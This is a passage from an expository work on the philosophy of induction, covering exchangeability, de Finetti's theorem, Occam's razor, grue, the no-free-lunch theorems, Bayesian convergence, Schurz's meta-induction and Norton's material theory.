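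Schurz considers the circular defence of counter-induction, that its past failures are a reason to expect it to succeed, exactly as worthless as the matching defence of induction. A Bayesian can also object that failures cannot count in a hypothesis's favour, because Bayes' theorem moves credence towards whichever hypotheses made the evidence more probable. The nearest coherent attitude is to believe from the start that counter-induction will fail for a long time and then succeed. That is a belief about particular sequences of events, and each further failure rules out some of them.

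Counter-induction about everything at once has a worse problem, because it can lead to incoherent credences. In a world where red and white balls strictly alternate, expecting the other colour always works. A person who is counter-inductive about colours will be fairly confident after each red ball that the next is white. If they are also counter-inductive about methods, their run of correct predictions gives them reason to expect a mistake, and so another red ball. These two credences conflict, so they must give up counter-induction at one level or the other. Induction can also conflict with itself across levels, but in many worlds its levels agree. Counter-induction about memory raises a similar difficulty, because the swapped formula needs a count of past balls, and someone who trusted their memory less each time it proved right would soon have no count to use.

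### Exchangeability and the sign of learning

The reasoner who knew that the urn held 10 balls of each colour was also counter-inductive, and rightly so, since each red ball they saw made the next less likely to be red. We need the concept of exchangeability to see when this can happen. A prior is exchangeable if the order of observations doesn't affect their joint probability. The philosopher W. E. Johnson introduced this idea in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later built a theory on it. All the urn priors above are exchangeable. The swapped formula gives a prior that isn't, because red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, while white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

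Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, reports de Finetti's general rule for exchangeable priors. After r successes and s failures, it can be written as

credence in another success = (r + 1) / [(r + 1) + q(s + 1)]

where q compares two prior probabilities for the total after one more trial: the probability of r successes divided by the probability of r + 1. If all totals started out equally likely, q is 1 and the formula is Laplace's. In the urn with 10 of each colour, the prior probabilities of three and four red balls in ten draws are in the ratio 16 to 49. Putting q = 16/49, r = 3 and s = 6 into the formula gives 7/11. The two reasoners follow the same rule with different values of q.

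De Finetti's best-known theorem applies to a reasoner who regards an infinite sequence of successes and failures as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the trials makes no difference to their credences. The reasoner's credences must then be exactly those of someone who believes the trials are independent, with a fixed chance p of success, but is unsure of the value of p. This holds even if the reasoner does not believe that chances exist. The probability of any particular sequence with r successes and s failures is the average of p^r(1 − p)^s over that person's credences about p.

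Such a reasoner cannot be counter-inductive. Kerns and Székely (2006) give a short proof in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. The probability of success on one trial is the average of p, and the probability of success on both of two trials is the average of p². The average of p² exceeds the square of the average of p by the variance of p, which is never negative. So one success either raises the reasoner's credence in the next or, if the reasoner was already certain of the value of p, leaves it unchanged. The same holds after any number of trials, because the rest of the sequence is still infinite and exchangeable.

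In a finite sequence the correlation between trials can be negative, but only slightly. If N exchangeable trials each have variance v and every pair has correlation c, the variance of their total is Nv[1 + (N − 1)c]. A variance cannot be negative, so c cannot be below −1/(N − 1). The urn with 20 balls reaches this limit, at −1/19. A correlation of −0.01 is possible only with about a hundred trials or fewer, and in an infinite sequence the correlation cannot be negative at all.

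The smallest example is drawing two balls from an urn with one red and one white ball, without putting the first back. Under de Finetti's formula, p would have to be certainly 0 because two red draws are impossible, and certainly 1 because two white draws are impossible. Kerns and Székely show that the formula can still work with negative weights, here −1/2 on p = 0, −1/2 on p = 1 and 2 on p = 1/2, but nobody can have a credence of −1/2. The formula becomes nearly accurate without negative weights when the trials are a small part of a long exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), proved that the first k of n exchangeable trials with two outcomes come within 4k/n of de Finetti's form. For ten trials out of a million, the differences in probability over all possible results add up to at most 0.00004. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis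 (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review such results and connect them with the difference between drawing balls with and without putting them back.

However, a finite supply is not enough to justify counter-induction. As Zabell recounts, the philosopher C. D. Broad considered in 1918 an urn with a finite but unknown number of black and white balls, where every proportion of the two colours is equally likely. He found that after m black balls and no white ones, the credence that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule again, however many balls the urn holds. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799. The reasoner who expected white balls to run out knew both the total and the mixture. Similarly, counter-induction about sunrises would be correct in a world that used up one sunrise per day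 from a fixed stock, but only if its inhabitants knew the size of the stock.

### What exchangeability takes for granted

Laplace's prior makes it hard to become confident in a law of nature. If an urn holds N balls and the first m drawn are black, the credence that all N are black is (m + 1)/(N + 1), which stays small until most of the balls have been drawn. For an infinite sequence, it is zero however long the run of successes. Using Laplace's figure of 1,826,213 recorded sunrises, Zabell calculates a credence of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years.

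Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch found the remedy in 1919: give a law without exceptions some credence at the start. If the law and Laplace's model each start with credence 1/2, then after m successes the credence in the law is (m + 1)/(m + 2), or 11/12 after ten. Zabell defends this against the complaint that it begs the question, arguing that giving the law no credence is no more open-minded, because it means being certain that the law is false.

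Zabell regards de Finetti's theorem as a solution to Hume's problem, because anyone who judges past and future trials exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. But that judgement already assumes a lot about the world, since it treats the order of the trials as irrelevant. Suppose stones fall three times and rise ever after. An exchangeable prior over infinite sequences gives that sequence a credence of exactly zero, so no evidence could lead someone with that prior to believe it. Neth gives a less extreme example. After green and blue emeralds have alternated a hundred times, Laplace's prior still gives the next colour in the pattern a credence of about 1/2, because it depends only on the totals. Zabell concedes that sunrises aren't exchangeable either. Almost everyone thinks the sun is far less likely to fail to rise tomorrow and return the day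 after than to rise tomorrow and fail the day after. De Finetti turned Hume's question into the question of whether trials are exchangeable, which is easier to state precisely, but someone who relied on his theorem in a world of changing laws would still get the wrong answer.

### Whether a prior can favour complexity

Chen's view requires giving changing laws less credence than constant ones. The usual justification is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. If Occam's razor followed from the probability axioms, it would hold under any physical laws.

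*A Proof of Occam's Razor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a weak version of the razor does follow. It assumes that there are infinitely many hypotheses, no two of which can both be true, and only finitely many at each level of complexity. Credences cannot add up to more than 1, so, as a commenter observes in *Is this point novel?*, at most n − 1 hypotheses can have a credence above 1/n. If a hypothesis has a credence of 1/1,000, at most 999 others can be at least as credible, and any hypothesis more complex than it and all of those others must have a lower credence. Because complexity has no upper limit, nobody can keep favoring more complex hypotheses indefinitely.

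The proof is correct, but it puts no limit on how long a preference for more complex hypotheses can last. A reasoner could give rising credences to the first N hypotheses, ordered from simplest to most complex, and falling credences only after that. If no one in that world ever writes down a hypothesis beyond the Nth, this reasoner favours the more complex hypothesis in every comparison that comes up. *Justifying Induction*, a follow-up, agrees that the razor people use in practice is stronger than the proven one and has no such proof.

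The same disagreement has arisen over learning algorithms. "Occam algorithms" search a limited number of the simplest candidate rules for one that fits the data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. A rule that is wrong in at least a tenth of cases has at most a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of fitting 100 independent examples, so the chance that any such rule among the candidates fits them all is under 3%. This calculation uses the number of candidates but not their simplicity. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann concluded in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches only the most complex candidates, would do as well.

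Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex candidates to search, since a rule can have infinitely many representations of ever greater length. They add that a search working upwards from the simplest rule will eventually include the true one, which an arbitrary selection might leave out. But they agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple rules more likely to be true, and they defend preferring such rules as a practical way to organise a search. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, agrees with Herrmann that Anti-Occam algorithms are possible. Shalizi finds them well defined once someone has fixed how to write the rules down, and notes that Occam algorithms depend on the same choice.

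That dependence is also a problem for an ambitious recent defence of the razor. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (Leuenberger, 2025) treats every scientific model as a computer program and counts how many of the programs that fit the data make each prediction. Most of these programs are long, but the most common prediction matches that of the shortest. Padding roughly explains why. A 10-bit program can be extended to 100 bits by adding 90 idle bits, which can be done in 2⁹⁰ ways, while a 20-bit program has only 2⁸⁰ such versions. The simpler model's prediction is therefore repeated by 1,024 times as many 100-bit programs. The Solomonoff prior builds the same advantage for short programs into a reasoner's credences.

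But program length depends on the programming language. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some language ranks their simplicity in that order, and that no finite amount of data rules such languages out. Leuenberger responds by choosing the lambda calculus, a language bare enough to be simple by common-sense standards, since its only operation is a kind of cutting and pasting. Leuenberger argues that an elaborate language could hide a complicated model behind a short name. This is a fair reason to measure complexity in a bare language, but not to expect the events of an arbitrary world to be simple by that measure. A world can obey a law that takes a million bits to write in the lambda calculus.

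### Grue, and which pattern counts as the same

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this dependence on language affects even the simplest inductions. In Neth's version, an emerald is "grue" if it is the first observed and is green, or if it is observed later and is blue. It is "bleen" if it is the first observed and is blue, or if it is observed later and is green. If two emeralds will be observed, a reasoner who treats the possible numbers of green emeralds as equally likely has a different prior from one who does the same for grue emeralds.

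| | All sequences equal | Numbers of green equal | Numbers of grue equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green, then blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, then green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, then blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Credence in a second green after a first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last column has the same probabilities that the swapped formula gives for two balls. This reasoner looks counter-inductive to anyone who thinks in terms of green and blue, but is doing ordinary induction in terms of grue and bleen. The first emerald was grue, so the reasoner's credence that the second is grue has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The definition of grue mentions the order of observation, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also have to mention the order to define a green emerald, as one that is grue and observed first, or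 bleen and observed later.

With three emeralds, the grue-based prior gives green, blue, blue a probability of 1/4 but blue, blue, green only 1/12, so it is not exchangeable when emeralds are described as green or blue. But it gives the same probability to any two sequences with equally many grue emeralds, which the green-based prior does not. Exchangeability therefore depends on the description, and failing to be exchangeable in one vocabulary is not enough to count against the grue-based prior. The prior that never learns is exchangeable in both vocabularies. Neth calls it the "Hume point", a label students suggested, in recognition of Hume's scepticism about induction.

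Neth considers a way to break the tie without appealing to anyone's language. If someone picks emeralds at random, and an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when they look at it, then green followed by blue should be as likely as blue followed by green, even within a longer series, and the grue-based prior misdescribes the situation. Neth is not sure that this settles the matter, since for a subjectivist each kind of exchangeability is just another judgement about how to learn. But the argument does identify a factual difference between the two priors. On Earth, looking at some emeralds doesn't change the colour of others. In a world where emeralds all began with the same colour and the first look at one switched the colour of the rest, they would be all grue or all bleen. Someone using the grue-based prior would learn to predict their colours sooner than someone using the green-based prior,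 who would have to recover from an initial mistake.

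## How learning methods fare across all possible worlds

Whether the green-based or the grue-based prior leads to faster learning depends on the world. A fairer comparison might cover every possible world instead of a chosen few. In the 1990s David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved that all methods perform equally well on average when each world counts equally. His results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

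### Eight worlds and sixteen rules

Suppose that a world consists of three bits, each 0 or 1, and that a forecaster sees the first two and predicts the third. There are eight such worlds. A rule must give an answer for each of the four openings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Here are three of them:

| World | Expect the second bit again | Expect the opposite of the second bit | Always expect 1 |
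|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 011 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |

Each of the sixteen rules is right in four of the eight worlds. The worlds form four pairs that differ only in the last bit, such as 110 and 111. A rule makes the same prediction for both worlds in a pair, so it is right in exactly one of them.

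The tie also holds for forecasters who predict every bit. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Across the eight possible worlds, each of the 128 ways to do this is right on all three days in one world, on two days in three worlds, on one day in three worlds, and on no days in one world.

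Wolpert's theorem concerns algorithms that learn from inputs paired with their correct outputs, then predict the outputs for new inputs. All such algorithms have the same error rate on new inputs when averaged over every possible assignment of outputs to inputs. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) applies this to cross-validation, a standard technique that tests several algorithms on held-back data and adopts the most accurate, and to "anti-cross-validation", which adopts the least accurate. Wolpert shows that under some priors over worlds, anti-cross-validation does better than random guessing while cross-validation does worse.

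Averaged over all possible worlds, learning methods tie when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, but not when it is scored by squared error. Over a pair of worlds that differ only in the last bit, a forecaster who predicts 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while one who predicts 0.5 has an average of 0.25. Always predicting 0.5, without learning from earlier bits, therefore gives the lowest average squared error across all worlds.

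### What the average assumes

Counting every world once amounts to adopting the equal-sequences prior, as critics pointed out soon after Wolpert published. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, one group wrote in 1995 that this prior defines a universe in which learning is impossible, which explains why all methods tie there.

Wolpert replies that the result does not need a uniform prior. If some other prior over worlds is correct but nobody knows which, one can average over all possible priors, and the methods tie again. An algorithm that beats another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Saying that the real world isn't uniformly random therefore gives no reason to prefer any particular algorithm unless one also says how the world departs from randomness.

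Schurz answers that a uniform average over priors is itself a uniform prior, one level up. With eight worlds, symmetry still gives each an overall probability of 1/8. The result also depends on which priors are averaged. Averaging only over priors that treat the bits as independent, with a fixed chance of a 1, produces Laplace's prior, under which the first rule in the table beats the second by three to one after 00 or 11. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert must justify using any distribution over worlds at all. Wolpert says that the theorems are a mathematical tool and make no claim about what anyone should believe. On that reading, they refute any defense of an algorithm that says only that nature has some structure, but they do not show that all algorithms are equally reasonable.

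A weaker result, which requires no averaging, is that for every method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results of this kind about endless sequences of bits. Suppose a method succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so a finite opening is enough to identify each sequence on which it succeeds. There are only countably many finite openings, meaning that one could list them all, so the method succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on the rest, which are too numerous to list.

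There is also no best method. Every method fails on some sequence. A new method can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, then switch to the old method after the first mismatch. The new method succeeds wherever the old one did, and also on that sequence. Hilary Putnam proved a version of this for computable methods in 1963.

### Why a Bayesian expects to reach the truth

Bayesians have often taken comfort from convergence theorems. These theorems concern a reasoner who conditionalises on each item in an endless sequence of data as it arrives. For any hypothesis H about the sequence, the reasoner must have a credence of 1, before seeing any data, that their credence in H will approach 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false. The sequences on which this doesn't happen form the reasoner's failure set, to which the reasoner always assigns a prior credence of 0.

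This guarantee comes from the reasoner's own credences. Someone certain that a coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads is also certain of converging on the truth, and will be wrong if the coin is fair. In 1963, the statistician David Freedman proved a better guarantee for processes like coin tosses and dice rolls, which have finitely many possible outcomes, fixed chances and independent trials. A reasoner is practically sure to find the true chances if their prior gives some credence to every range of values around them.

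This kind of open-mindedness does not guarantee success when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports Freedman's discovery that a prior can leave room for the true chances and still be practically sure to lead the reasoner to a false set of chances. Some priors avoid this problem.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

"Orgulity" in Belot's title is an old word for pride. His main example is a reasoner who sees a sequence one bit at a time and must judge whether it has a property that no finite record can settle, such as eventually repeating itself.

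A simple case is whether a sequence will at some point turn into 0s forever. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 1/2 that all the bits are fair coin flips. The other 1/2 is spread over hypotheses on which the coin flips stop after n bits and only 0s follow, with a credence of 1/4 for n = 0, 1/8 for n = 1, and so on, halving each time. An unkind world could then produce the following record:

| Latest bits | Total bits | Credence in 0s forever |
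|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 000 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 0000000 | 13 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.00006 |

If the runs of 0s keep growing in this way, the reasoner's credence will rise above 1/2 and collapse again infinitely often. The reasoner never settles on the right answer, which is "no" because another 1 always comes. The reasoner also began with a credence of 0 that this would happen, because coin flips seldom produce such long runs, and the runs needed grow so fast that the reasoner expects only finitely many of them.

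Belot proves that such sequences are typical for any prior under which no finite amount of evidence permanently settles the reasoner's opinion. "Typical" is defined by a game in which two players take turns adding any finite string of bits to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the result into it. Here the second player can do this by adding, on each turn, enough 0s to raise the reasoner's credence above 1/2 and then a 1 to bring it down, whatever the first player does.

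Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences, but he objects that Bayesians must be certain they will avoid failure, which he describes as "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". Adjusting the prior does not help. A reasoner can move some credence to the sequences on which they would have failed, but the new prior will fail on another set of sequences and give that set a credence of 0.

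Belot considers two objections. The first is that the sequences in the failure set are like sceptical fantasies, which a reasonable person may ignore. He replies that in a sceptical fantasy the evidence never reveals the error, whereas here observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about which sequence is coming. The second is that reason forbids the open-minded priors that have this problem. Belot asks us to imagine recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion is closer to Saturn. It would be strange, he argues, if rationality required us to let some finite record settle forever whether the pattern repeats.

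A third reply is to question the convergence theorems' assumption of countable additivity, which extends the addition rule from two exclusive possibilities to infinitely many. The three axioms of coherence do not include it. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject countable additivity may doubt that they will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also defend modest credences against Belot. However, rejecting countable additivity permits some deceptive credences, which can approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

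There is also reason to doubt that typicality in Belot's sense should worry anyone. *Pride and Probability* stresses that his notion is topological and has nothing to do with probability. Belot notes that, for any number of repetitions, a typical sequence begins with some string repeated that many times. For a thousand repetitions, the probability that coin flips would do this is about 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹. A typical failure can therefore be extremely improbable. Failure is also not typical for every question, although every sufficiently complex class of questions contains some for which it is. Belot's results are good evidence that no prior can guarantee success, but they do not show that a Bayesian is likely to fail.

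### Reichenbach's wager

If no method is sure to succeed, a more modest aim is to do as well as any available method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pursued this aim in the 1930s. He accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but argued that we have nothing to lose by using it. His rule was to take the frequency of an event so far as an estimate of its frequency in the long run. If the frequency has a limit, the rule's estimates will approach it, and otherwise there is no limit for any method to find.

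Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* sets out the main faults in this argument. Infinitely many other rules also find the limit if there is one, including rules that make absurd predictions for the first million years. A sequence can also be predictable without having a limiting frequency. One example is the sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The frequency of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every bit. A clairvoyant could also predict every bit of a sequence that has no pattern.

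Reichenbach replied that the clairvoyant's record would give inductive grounds for trusting the clairvoyant. But his rule would then have to predict both events and the success of people who predict events, and he never explained how it could do both. Schurz addressed this with meta-induction, which applies induction only to the track records of methods and leaves predictions about events to the methods themselves.

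### How meta-induction works

The procedure comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Each event and each prediction has a value from 0 to 1.

1. List the m methods whose predictions and past records are available.
2. After each event, add the distance between each method's prediction and the event to that method's total loss, L.
3. Give each method a weight of e^(−ηL), so that a larger loss means a smaller weight. After n rounds, the learning rate η is √(8 ln m/(n + 1)).
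4. Predict the weighted average of the methods' next predictions.

Suppose there are two methods, with total losses of 2 and 6 after ten rounds. The learning rate is 0.71, so the first method has about 17 times the weight of the second (e^(0.71 × 4)). If they now predict 0.9 and 0.2, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.86.

A method's success rate is 1 minus its average loss. Schurz uses a theorem that the meta-inductivist's success rate after n rounds is never more than 1.77 × √(ln m/n) below the best method's. This shortfall is called regret. The theorem requires no assumption about the world, so it holds whether events follow fixed laws, changing laws or no pattern.

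| Methods | Rounds | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.21 |

With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist scores at most 85 points below the best method. An earlier version, which Sterkenburg also describes, weights each method by how far it has outperformed the meta-inductivist. Its shortfall per round is at most √(m/n) for m methods and n rounds. That is 0.1 in this case, but the bound is useless for a million methods.

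This procedure is closely related to conditionalisation. Suppose the methods issue probabilities, and each method's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If η is 1, then e^(−L) is the probability that a method gave to the whole record. The weights then equal the posteriors of a Bayesian who began with equal credence in each method, and the procedure makes the same prediction as that Bayesian.

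The regret bound for this Bayesian has a one-step proof. The Bayesian's probability for the record is the average of the m methods' probabilities, so it is at least 1/m of the best method's. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian's total loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln m. For ten methods this is 2.3, however many rounds there are. If the priors are unequal, the bound for a method with prior w is ln(1/w). The reasoner who gave Laplace's model a credence of one in a million could lose at most 13.8 more than someone who had used that model from the start.

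This gives Bayesians a guarantee that does not rely on their own confidence and holds in every world, even if all the hypotheses are false. But the guarantee is only relative to the methods they included, and it depends on how loss is measured. When loss is simple distance, as in the four steps above, η has to shrink over the rounds, and the weights are no longer ordinary posteriors.

### Clairvoyants and demons

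Schurz tests meta-induction on worlds where Reichenbach's defense of induction fails. Suppose nine of ten methods are guesswork and the tenth belongs to a clairvoyant who is never wrong. After 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's success rate must be at least 0.915, even though the events contain no pattern that would have helped predict them.

Deceivers are harder to handle. The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record. Suppose there are ten demons who can see which of them the meta-inductivist is about to copy. The chosen demon deliberately predicts wrongly, while the other nine predict correctly. Its record then falls behind, another demon becomes the favourite, and the process repeats. Each demon is wrong in only one round out of ten, so its success rate is 0.9, but the meta-inductivist's is 0 because it copies the wrong prediction every time.

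The weighted average avoids this trap. The demons' records stay nearly equal, so their weights do too. Since nine of the ten predict correctly, the meta-inductivist scores about 0.9. The regret bound also covers any cleverer strategy the demons might use against the weights, so they can make the meta-inductivist do badly only by doing almost as badly themselves.

This protection requires graded predictions. Suppose a forecaster must predict either 0 or 1, and the outcome is always the other bit. The forecaster is always wrong, yet one of the two methods "always 0" and "always 1" must be right at least half the time. Choosing at random, with probabilities set by the weights, restores the guarantee on average, but only if the outcome cannot depend on the random choice. Schurz prefers a group of meta-inductivists who divide their yes-or-no predictions in proportion to the weights. The guarantee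 then applies to the group's average success, though an individual member may still do badly.

### Wolpert against Schurz

These guarantees seem to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Schurz (2016) acknowledged this apparent conflict in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* and called the main theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Both sides agree that the mathematics is consistent but disagree about which comparison matters.

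Suppose a meta-inductivist predicts 1,000 bits by drawing on two methods, "always 0" and "always 1". In a world of only 0s, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least 0.95, while that of "always 1" is 0. In no world does "always 1" beat the meta-inductivist by more than 0.05. Yet both average exactly 1/2 over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ worlds, because narrow losses in a great many worlds offset the meta-inductivist's large wins in a few orderly ones.

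Wolpert calls this a head-to-head advantage and accepts that it is real. But he argues that only expected performance matters in standard Bayesian decision theory, so a smaller worst defeat is no reason to prefer a method. He concludes that Schurz has not solved Hume's problem. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, which weakens the guarantee in scientific practice.

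Schurz replies that the tie still comes from the equal-sequences prior. That prior gives a total credence of 0 to the endless sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such sequences, and Schurz sees no reason to exclude them in advance. This is a good answer to the claim that all methods are equally promising, but not to someone who holds the equal-sequences prior, since for that person a narrow defeat is as likely to matter as the averages imply.

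Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about whether Schurz favours a particular prior. Wolpert says Schurz thinks people should treat all frequencies as equally likely, and objects that statistical physics contradicts this view. For a magnet made of many tiny spins that point up or down, physicists treat all patterns of a given energy as equally likely. Schurz denies ever recommending such a prior, and the regret bound uses none. He also objects that a credence held before any evidence is not a claim about how spins behave. Still, the physics shows that a distribution that undermines induction can be the right one for some systems under our own laws.

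Wolpert also argues that every method has an opposite that does well under some priors where the original fails. Schurz accepts this for rivals whose predictions the meta-inductivist cannot see. Once it can see the opposite method's predictions, that method is added to the list, and the bound applies to it too.

### From meta-induction back to induction

Meta-induction alone gives no reason to expect the sun to rise. Schurz adds a premise from experience: inductive methods have so far done better than alternatives such as astrology and prophecy. Meta-induction therefore favours inductive methods. The argument avoids Hume's circle because the defence of meta-induction is purely mathematical.

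Sterkenburg thinks this argument largely succeeds but justifies less than Schurz wants. If scientific method has a weight of 0.3 and seven rivals have 0.1 each, the rivals together can still outweigh it. Following science is justified only if its record is so much better than its rivals' that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, the argument supports only science's next prediction. If science began to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would start to abandon it, so there is no justification today for a policy of always following it. Schurz has since developed a version meant to support generalisations as well as single predictions. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, goes further than Sterkenburg and disputes the step from meta-induction to the use of ordinary induction.

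Another difficulty is deciding which methods to include. In a sequel, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the guarantee must still hold when new methods are added. Schurz has a theorem for this case, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. If the number doubled every round, (ln m)/n would stay at 0.69, and the bound would never shrink.

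In the most recent criticism, *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) accepts Schurz's mathematics but disputes the appeal to experience. Bakshi first asks how to tell which methods count as inductive, since nobody can check induction's record without knowing which predictions belong to it. He then points out that many methods have exactly the same record as ordinary induction but will diverge from it later. One of them, like H3 in the stone example, predicts that stones will fall until today and rise from tomorrow. A meta-inductivist who includes both this method and ordinary induction must give them equal weight, and will predict 0.5 for the next stone.

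Schurz had already offered two answers to such cases. First, nobody has used these methods, so they have no real track record, and human minds can follow only finitely many methods. Second, he cites a theorem about methods that switch between simpler ones, such as induction and its opposite. A suitable meta-inductivist who tracks only the simpler methods can do as well in the long run as any such combination, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The theorem shows that a meta-inductivist can recover if the stones do start to rise, but it gives no reason to expect them to fall tomorrow, which was Hume's question. The first answer does give a reason to leave the strange method off the list, but it rests on human habits, and people in another world might have different ones.

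### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a different lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern methods that turn data directly into conclusions. Most real learning algorithms also need a model, a set of hypotheses that the user thinks worth considering. Conditionalisation is the clearest example, because it needs a prior. Such a method needs to do as well as possible if the model is right, but it does not need to succeed in every world.

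By this standard, some methods are better than others. A Bayesian whose prior expresses their real beliefs expects conditionalisation to do best, and so cannot rate a method that chooses the worst hypothesis as highly. Even if the prior is only a convenient choice, theorems show that credences approach the truth at a known rate whichever hypothesis in a suitable model is true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in the same way. Wolpert's priors that favour anti-cross-validation still exist, but someone with reason to believe one of them would build a different model.

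The user still needs a reason to trust the model, and if that reason comes from earlier inductions, those relied on models too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress and do not claim to have stopped it. They think it is at least closer to the problem scientists face, since scientific inquiries depend on particular assumptions about their subjects rather than on one general assumption that nature is uniform.

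## The view that local facts justify every induction

If scientific inquiries depend on particular assumptions about their subjects, induction may need nothing more general. In his material theory of induction, Norton argues that facts about a subject justify inductions about that subject, and that no rule justifies inductions about every subject. He summarizes this as "all induction is local". In a world with different laws, different facts would hold, so different inductions would be justified.

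### Two inferences of the same form

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, compares two inferences. One is that because a sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, all samples of bismuth do. The other is that because the temperature in Pittsburgh was 8°C at noon on the first day of the new millennium, it will be 8°C there at noon on the first day of every new millennium. Both go from one case to all cases, but only the inference about bismuth is a good one. According to Norton, this is because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas the weather has no such uniformity. The bismuth inference still carries some risk, since a few elements, such as sulfur, have several solid forms with different melting points.

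Norton (2003), *A Material Theory of Induction*, used an earlier version of the example that contrasted bismuth with wax, a name for many different mixtures. Such contrasts puzzled John Stuart Mill so much in the nineteenth century that he said whoever could explain them "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

An obvious repair, allowing generalisation only from uniform properties, requires a definition of "uniform". It is hard to give one without mentioning chemistry or weather, except by saying that generalising from the property works. Marie Curie inferred from a speck of radium chloride that all radium chloride would form crystals like those of barium chloride. Norton (2020) points out in *Author's responses* that her sample was also tiny, in Paris and prepared by Curie, and that she did not generalise from those properties. She relied on nineteenth-century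 work on crystals to choose which property to generalise.

### The argument from inhospitable worlds

*What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of Norton's 2021 book, turns these examples into a general argument. The conclusion of an induction goes beyond its premises, so for every kind of induction there is some possible world in which it fails. For example, even if every past winter in some place was snowy, the next may not be. A world is hospitable to an induction if its facts let that induction succeed. A world with a stable climate is hospitable to the inference that the next winter will be snowy, while one with a warming climate is not. Anyone who makes this inference presupposes that their world is hospitable to it, and Norton holds that the inference needs no justification beyond the truth of this presupposition.

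An induction can therefore go wrong in two ways. If a winter in a stable climate turns out to be snowless, a prediction of snow was reasonable but false. Predicting snow because past winters were snowy is a mistake if the climate is warming, even if snow does fall.

One could object that local facts only partly justify an induction, and that a universal rule provides the rest of the justification. Norton replies that whatever the rule adds must also go beyond the known facts. The rule would then fail in some worlds, so using it would presuppose the further fact that ours is not one of them.

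The other premise is that no single fact justifies every induction. Mill proposed the uniformity of nature as such a fact, but the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1953 that every version of this principle is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful". Bertrand Russell offered five more specific postulates in 1948, including one that rules out action at a distance. Norton observes that if all induction needed this postulate, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where distant objects acted on each other directly. It would be strange if a change in how forces work made learning impossible.

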